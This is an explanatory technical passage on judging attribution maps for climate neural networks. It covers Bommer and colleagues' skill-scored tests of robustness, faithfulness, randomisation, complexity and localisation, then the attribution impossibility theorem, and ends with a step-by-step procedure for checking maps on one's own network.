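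Noise and sign loss can also make a map misleading, even when the question, baseline and grouping are the same. Sign loss is easier to diagnose because it comes from the method, whereas noise can also come from random sampling or from the network itself. Repeating the calculation reveals noise from random sampling, as it did for FogNet's superpixels. But a method such as Input×Gradient gives exactly the same map every time, so repeating it can't show whether the noise comes from the method or the network.

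## Checking a map when the truth is unknown

When methods disagree on a real forecast and there is no true map to compare them with, researchers can test for properties they expect a good map to have. In *Finding the right XAI method* (2024), Philine Bommer and four colleagues tested for five such properties using climate data.

### Five tests that need no true map

In this table, R(x) is the map for input x, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared values.

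| Property | How to compute the score | Good score |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Add slight noise δ to the input several times, and take the largest value of ‖R(x + δ) − R(x)‖ / ‖δ‖ | Low |
| Faithfulness | Replace the top-ranked 1%, 2% and so on up to 50% of cells, and record how often the network still predicts the same class | Low |
| Randomisation | Scramble the network's weights layer by layer, and average the correlation between the new maps and the original | Low |
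| Complexity | Calculate the Gini index of the map's absolute values, which is 0 if all cells are equal and close to 1 if one cell has everything | High |
| Localisation | Choose a region beforehand, and count what share of the top-ranked cells lies inside it | High |

The team also used a second score for each property. For faithfulness, they replaced 40 random cells at a time with random numbers between 0 and 1, then correlated the cells' summed attributions with the change in the prediction. Krell and colleagues later used a similar correlation but replaced cells with zeros. For randomisation, the team compared the map for the predicted class with the map for another class.

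Because the scores have different scales, the team converted each one to a skill score, which is 0 for a map of random numbers and 1 for a perfect result:

skill = (score − random map's score) / (perfect score − random map's score)

The robustness test used a new random map as the baseline for every noisy copy of the input. A skill of 0.9 means that a method's map changed a tenth as much as pure noise would, which is not a demanding standard. The randomisation test kept the random map fixed, so its correlation with itself was 1. A skill of 0.6 on this test means that the maps before and after scrambling had an average correlation of 0.4.

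### Predicting the decade from a temperature map

Bommer's team trained two networks to predict the decade from a map of one year's average temperatures. The maps came from 40 simulations with one climate model, covering 1920 to 2080 on a grid of 13,680 cells. One network was fully connected, and the other had a single convolutional layer. They predicted the right decade for 67% and 71% of the test maps, respectively, and their estimates of the year were typically off by about five years.

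The team scored nine methods on the fully connected network, mostly by averaging over 50 correctly predicted maps. They used a zero baseline for integrated gradients and Deep SHAP.

| Property | Skill | Methods that did best |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 0.85–0.93 | No clear difference |
| Faithfulness | Below 0 to 0.6 | Input×Gradient, integrated gradients, LRP-z |
| Complexity (Gini index) | Up to 0.47 | Attribution methods |
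| Localisation | Up to about 0.3 | LRP-α1β0 |
| Randomisation (scrambled weights) | 0.58–0.99 | Saliency and its variants |

No method scored best on every criterion. Integrated gradients, LRP-z and Input×Gradient scored well on robustness and faithfulness and relatively well on complexity, but their maps changed less than saliency maps when the team scrambled the network's weights. Saliency, SmoothGrad and two related methods that add noise to the weights had the opposite strengths. LRP-α1β0 scored only 0.42 on faithfulness and came last on randomisation.

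On the convolutional network, the faithfulness and randomisation results were similar, but robustness varied much more between methods. Composite LRP was the most robust, although it scored lower on faithfulness than the other leading methods and came last on localisation.

The team recommends that scientists decide which properties matter for their task, score the methods on those properties, and choose accordingly. For the fully connected network, the team would choose LRP-z and suggests adding a sensitivity method such as SmoothGrad for a different view.

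### Where these scores would have misled

The faithfulness ranking largely matches the one from the synthetic temperature data, where Input×Gradient, integrated gradients and LRP-z also did best. The match is encouraging, but it doesn't validate the faithfulness scores because the two studies used different networks and tasks.

A scientist who wanted attributions could hardly have used robustness to choose a method, since all the methods scored about the same. Randomisation would have been a worse guide, because it ranks saliency and SmoothGrad first.

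A correct attribution map can do badly on a randomisation test because attributions depend on the input as well as the weights. Suppose a linear network has weights of 1 and 2 for two cells with anomalies of 0.1 and 3. The contributions are 0.1 and 6, and if scrambling swaps the weights, they become 0.2 and 3. The second cell still dominates, so the attribution map keeps nearly the same pattern, while the saliency map, which shows the slopes, reverses its order. The test would rate saliency higher even though both maps are correct for what they measure.

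Localisation has a different weakness, which is that an error may raise a map's score. Bommer's team chose the North Atlantic as the region because its cooling is a known feature of climate change. LRP-α1β0 scored best on the fully connected network. In the synthetic temperature data, the same rule coloured the whole Atlantic red, meaning a positive contribution, in a sample where the Atlantic had lowered the output. A localisation test for the Atlantic could have given that map a high score.

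The settings also limited the localisation score. The North Atlantic region covers about 600 cells, but the score counted the top 10% of the map, or 1,368 cells. Even a map that ranked every cell in the region first would have had only 44% of its top cells there, for a skill of about 0.4. The low scores therefore partly reflect the region's size. The team acknowledges that the region's size or location may have been a poor choice, and that the score also depends on whether the network learned to use the region.

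A more concentrated map is also not necessarily better. In the first example image of circular and square frames, 450 of the true map's 4,225 pixels are nonzero, all with the same magnitude, so its Gini index is 0.89. A map that left out the circle, which counted against the prediction, would have a higher Gini index of 0.94, but its pattern correlation with the true map would fall from 1 to 0.79.

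Even the faithfulness scores need care. Some of the saliency maps scored below zero, but a correct map can do so too. For example, a linear model might have standardised anomalies as inputs and weights that average zero and are unrelated to the anomalies. If we replace random cells with numbers between 0 and 1, the model's exact attribution map gets a faithfulness correlation of about 0.87, and its exact saliency map gets about −0.43. The saliency score is negative because the replacement values average 0.5 while the anomalies average 0, not because the slopes are wrong.

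For convolutional networks, the two kinds of evidence seem to conflict. Composite LRP matched the truth best on the circles and squares but scored lower on faithfulness in the decade study. The difference could be real, since the decade network has only one convolutional layer and its slopes may be less noisy. Bommer's team also used a different mix of LRP rules. Running the faithfulness tests on the circles and squares would show whether the method closest to the truth also scores highest.

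Faithfulness scores are averaged over the whole map and many samples, so a good score can't show which method is right when two disagree about one region. For the year 2068, for example, Deep SHAP and LRP-z gave parts of the North Atlantic opposite signs.

### Unstable maps and impossible weather

Higgs and colleagues object to robustness as a general standard for judging maps in weather and climate. Near a tipping point, a small change in the atmosphere can have a large effect, so a map that changes abruptly may be physically realistic. In the Lorenz system, for example, the correct slopes change quickly near the crossing between the two lobes.

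The earlier grid cell example shows that instability can be correct for one method and an error for another. The cell's local function rises with a slope of 0.4 up to an anomaly of 1.5, then falls with a slope of −0.5.

| Anomaly | Slope | Input×Gradient | True contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.49 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.876 |
| 1.51 | −0.5 | −0.76 | 0.875 |

Saliency and Input×Gradient would both score badly on robustness here. The change in saliency is correct because the slope reverses, while the change in Input×Gradient is an error because the contribution stays almost the same. The robustness score alone can't distinguish these cases.

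Faithfulness tests that change grid cells independently can create impossible weather, just as deletion tests can. Higgs and colleagues suggest instead changing "super-features", which are groups of cells or variables that belong together physically, such as a whole low-pressure system. This would make the test more realistic, but the test would no longer check how a method divides the attribution within each group.

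Retraining a network on only the inputs that a map highlights is a way to check the map without giving the network altered data. In an air-pollution study that Higgs and colleagues describe, a small set of inputs accounted for about 80% of the LRP relevance, and a network retrained on that set was about as accurate as the original. Similar accuracy doesn't confirm that the map was right, though, because the retrained network may be using a correlated input that the original ignored.

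### What the impossibility theorem rules out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that attributions from integrated gradients or SHAP don't, in general, show whether increasing an input would raise a model's prediction. A positive attribution for a patch of ocean therefore isn't enough to justify the common conclusion that further warming there would raise the predicted rainfall.

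It applies to every method that satisfies completeness and linearity. Linearity here means that if the model is a sum with one term per input, each input gets the attribution it would get from its own term alone.

Two functions of a single anomaly are enough to show the problem. Both start at 0 when the anomaly is 0.

| Function | Output at 1.5 | Slope above 1.5 | Output at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.88 | −0.5 | 0.63 |
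| B | 0.38 | 0.5 | 0.63 |

With an anomaly of 2 and a baseline of zero, completeness requires an attribution of 0.63 for both A and B, since there is only one input. More warming would lower the output of A and raise the output of B, but the identical attributions don't show this difference.

The general proof is similar. Bilodeau and colleagues fix the model's behaviour near the input, then change it farther away, towards the baseline, to give the attribution any value they like. The proof requires a family of models, such as ReLU networks, that is flexible enough to include these functions, and a baseline that isn't confined to the immediate neighbourhood of the input.

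They express the result as a limit on guessing. Suppose a scientist uses a fixed rule to decide from the attributions whether a model's output would rise or fall. We take the rule's lowest accuracy among models whose output would rise and its lowest accuracy among models whose output would fall. These two accuracies can't add up to more than 1, which tossing a coin already achieves with ½ for each.

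This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't mean every such guess about a trained network has a 50% chance of being wrong. If the network is linear and the baseline is zero, for example, dividing an input's attribution by the input's value gives the exact slope. To see what happens in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They changed single inputs by up to 10% of their range and checked whether attributions predicted the direction of the change in output, or which inputs had a large effect. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost all the tests. Saliency, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but no method did well on the images.

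The theorem doesn't apply to saliency for sufficiently small changes, because saliency measures the slope directly. In the example, the slopes of −0.5 and 0.5 distinguish A from B. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on the changed inputs. This can take many runs, about 20,000 by their estimate to check reliably whether a model responds to small changes in ten pixels, if its output can't change too steeply. Testing one physically plausible change, such as warming a whole patch of ocean by one degree, takes only one extra run.

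### What it means for the benchmarks

The theorem doesn't contradict the good scores on the synthetic temperature data, because the benchmark tests how much each cell contributed relative to the baseline, not what would happen if the cell became warmer.

The two properties in the theorem guarantee the right answer for the benchmark's formula. Linearity ensures that each cell's attribution depends only on its own local function. Completeness then requires that attribution to equal the function's value at the anomaly minus its value at the baseline, which is the true contribution. But even a perfect score would not justify using the map to predict the effect of further warming.

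Later papers have misstated the result. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, describe it as proving that completeness and linearity can't coexist, but integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

Caraker and colleagues prove a different theorem, about retraining. Suppose two inputs are so similar that one trained network relies more on the first and an equally good one relies more on the second. A ranking that is faithful to each network must reverse the order of the inputs from one network to the other, so it can't stay the same after retraining. It can stay stable only by calling the two inputs tied. For climate maps, this supports the earlier finding that a single network may not show which of two neighbouring ocean cells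 matters.

### A procedure for one's own network

None of the substitute tests is reliable alone, so a scientist with a real network can first build a synthetic problem that resembles the real one and test the methods on it. The steps below combine this approach with checks on the real network.

1. **State the question and the baseline.** Write down which output the map should explain and what to compare it with, such as this month's forecast against the average for the season. Then run the network on the baseline. If it predicts something absurd, such as negative rainfall, the map will explain a meaningless difference, and an observed state may be a better choice. If the question is what would happen under a change, skip attribution and run the network with that change.

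2. **Build a synthetic dataset that resembles the real one.** Estimate the correlations between the real inputs, draw artificial maps from them, and calculate outputs from a known function. Use the same network design as for the real problem. Make one dataset as large as the real one and another that is much larger. Add noise to the outputs in the smaller dataset until the network predicts them about as well as it predicts the real data, or the test will be too easy.

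The artificial maps may not resemble the real ones. Rainfall, for instance, is often zero and never negative, so a bell curve is a poor model for it. The grid can also be too fine for the data. With 13,680 cells and 2,000 monthly maps, the estimated correlations describe fewer than 2,000 independent patterns, so many functions would fit the artificial data equally well. A coarser grid reduces this problem. If the real inputs probably act jointly, the function should include some products of inputs, with a stated rule for dividing each product's contribution among them.

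3. **Score the candidate methods.** Compare each map with the truth by pattern correlation, and check the signs and the total separately. Repeat this with several random functions, and include the input field itself as a control that uses no network. If the best method barely beats the control, or a different method wins each time, the test gives no basis for choosing one. If a method does well on the large dataset but badly on the small one, the likely cause is that the network has too little data to learn the right function, so switching methods won't help much. The faithfulness tests are also worth running here. If they rank the methods differently from the true maps, they are a poor guide for the real network.

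4. **Retrain the real network several times.** Change only the random starting weights, and compare the maps for the same prediction. Low agreement means that a single map may say more about one training run than about the climate. To compare two regions, Caraker and colleagues' test divides the average difference in their importance by its standard error. Suppose that over five networks the average difference is 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The result is 0.3 / (0.5/√5) = 1.3, below their threshold of 1.96, so the two regions should count as tied. An ordinary t-test would require 2.8 with only five networks. They recommend averaging at least 25 networks for a stable ranking, which may be too expensive for a large weather model.

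5. **Compare fine and coarse maps.** Add up the attributions in blocks of increasing size, and also run the method on whole blocks if it allows this. If the networks disagree about single cells but agree about blocks, report the blocks. A warning sign is a region that changes sign when the block boundaries move, because positive and negative cells may be cancelling. If adding up cells gives a different answer from running the method on blocks, the inputs may act jointly, or the method may need more samples.

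6. **Report the settings.** *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends stating how the method represents missing inputs, the baseline, the path from the baseline to the input, how the method alters inputs, and the rule for passing relevance through the network, where these apply. Readers also need the software version, the number of steps or samples, and any scaling of the finished map. For the decade networks, *Finding the right XAI method* lists the zero baseline for integrated gradients but not the number of steps, so anyone repeating the calculation has to look up the software's default. If a colleague can't reproduce the map from the description and the trained network, the description is incomplete.
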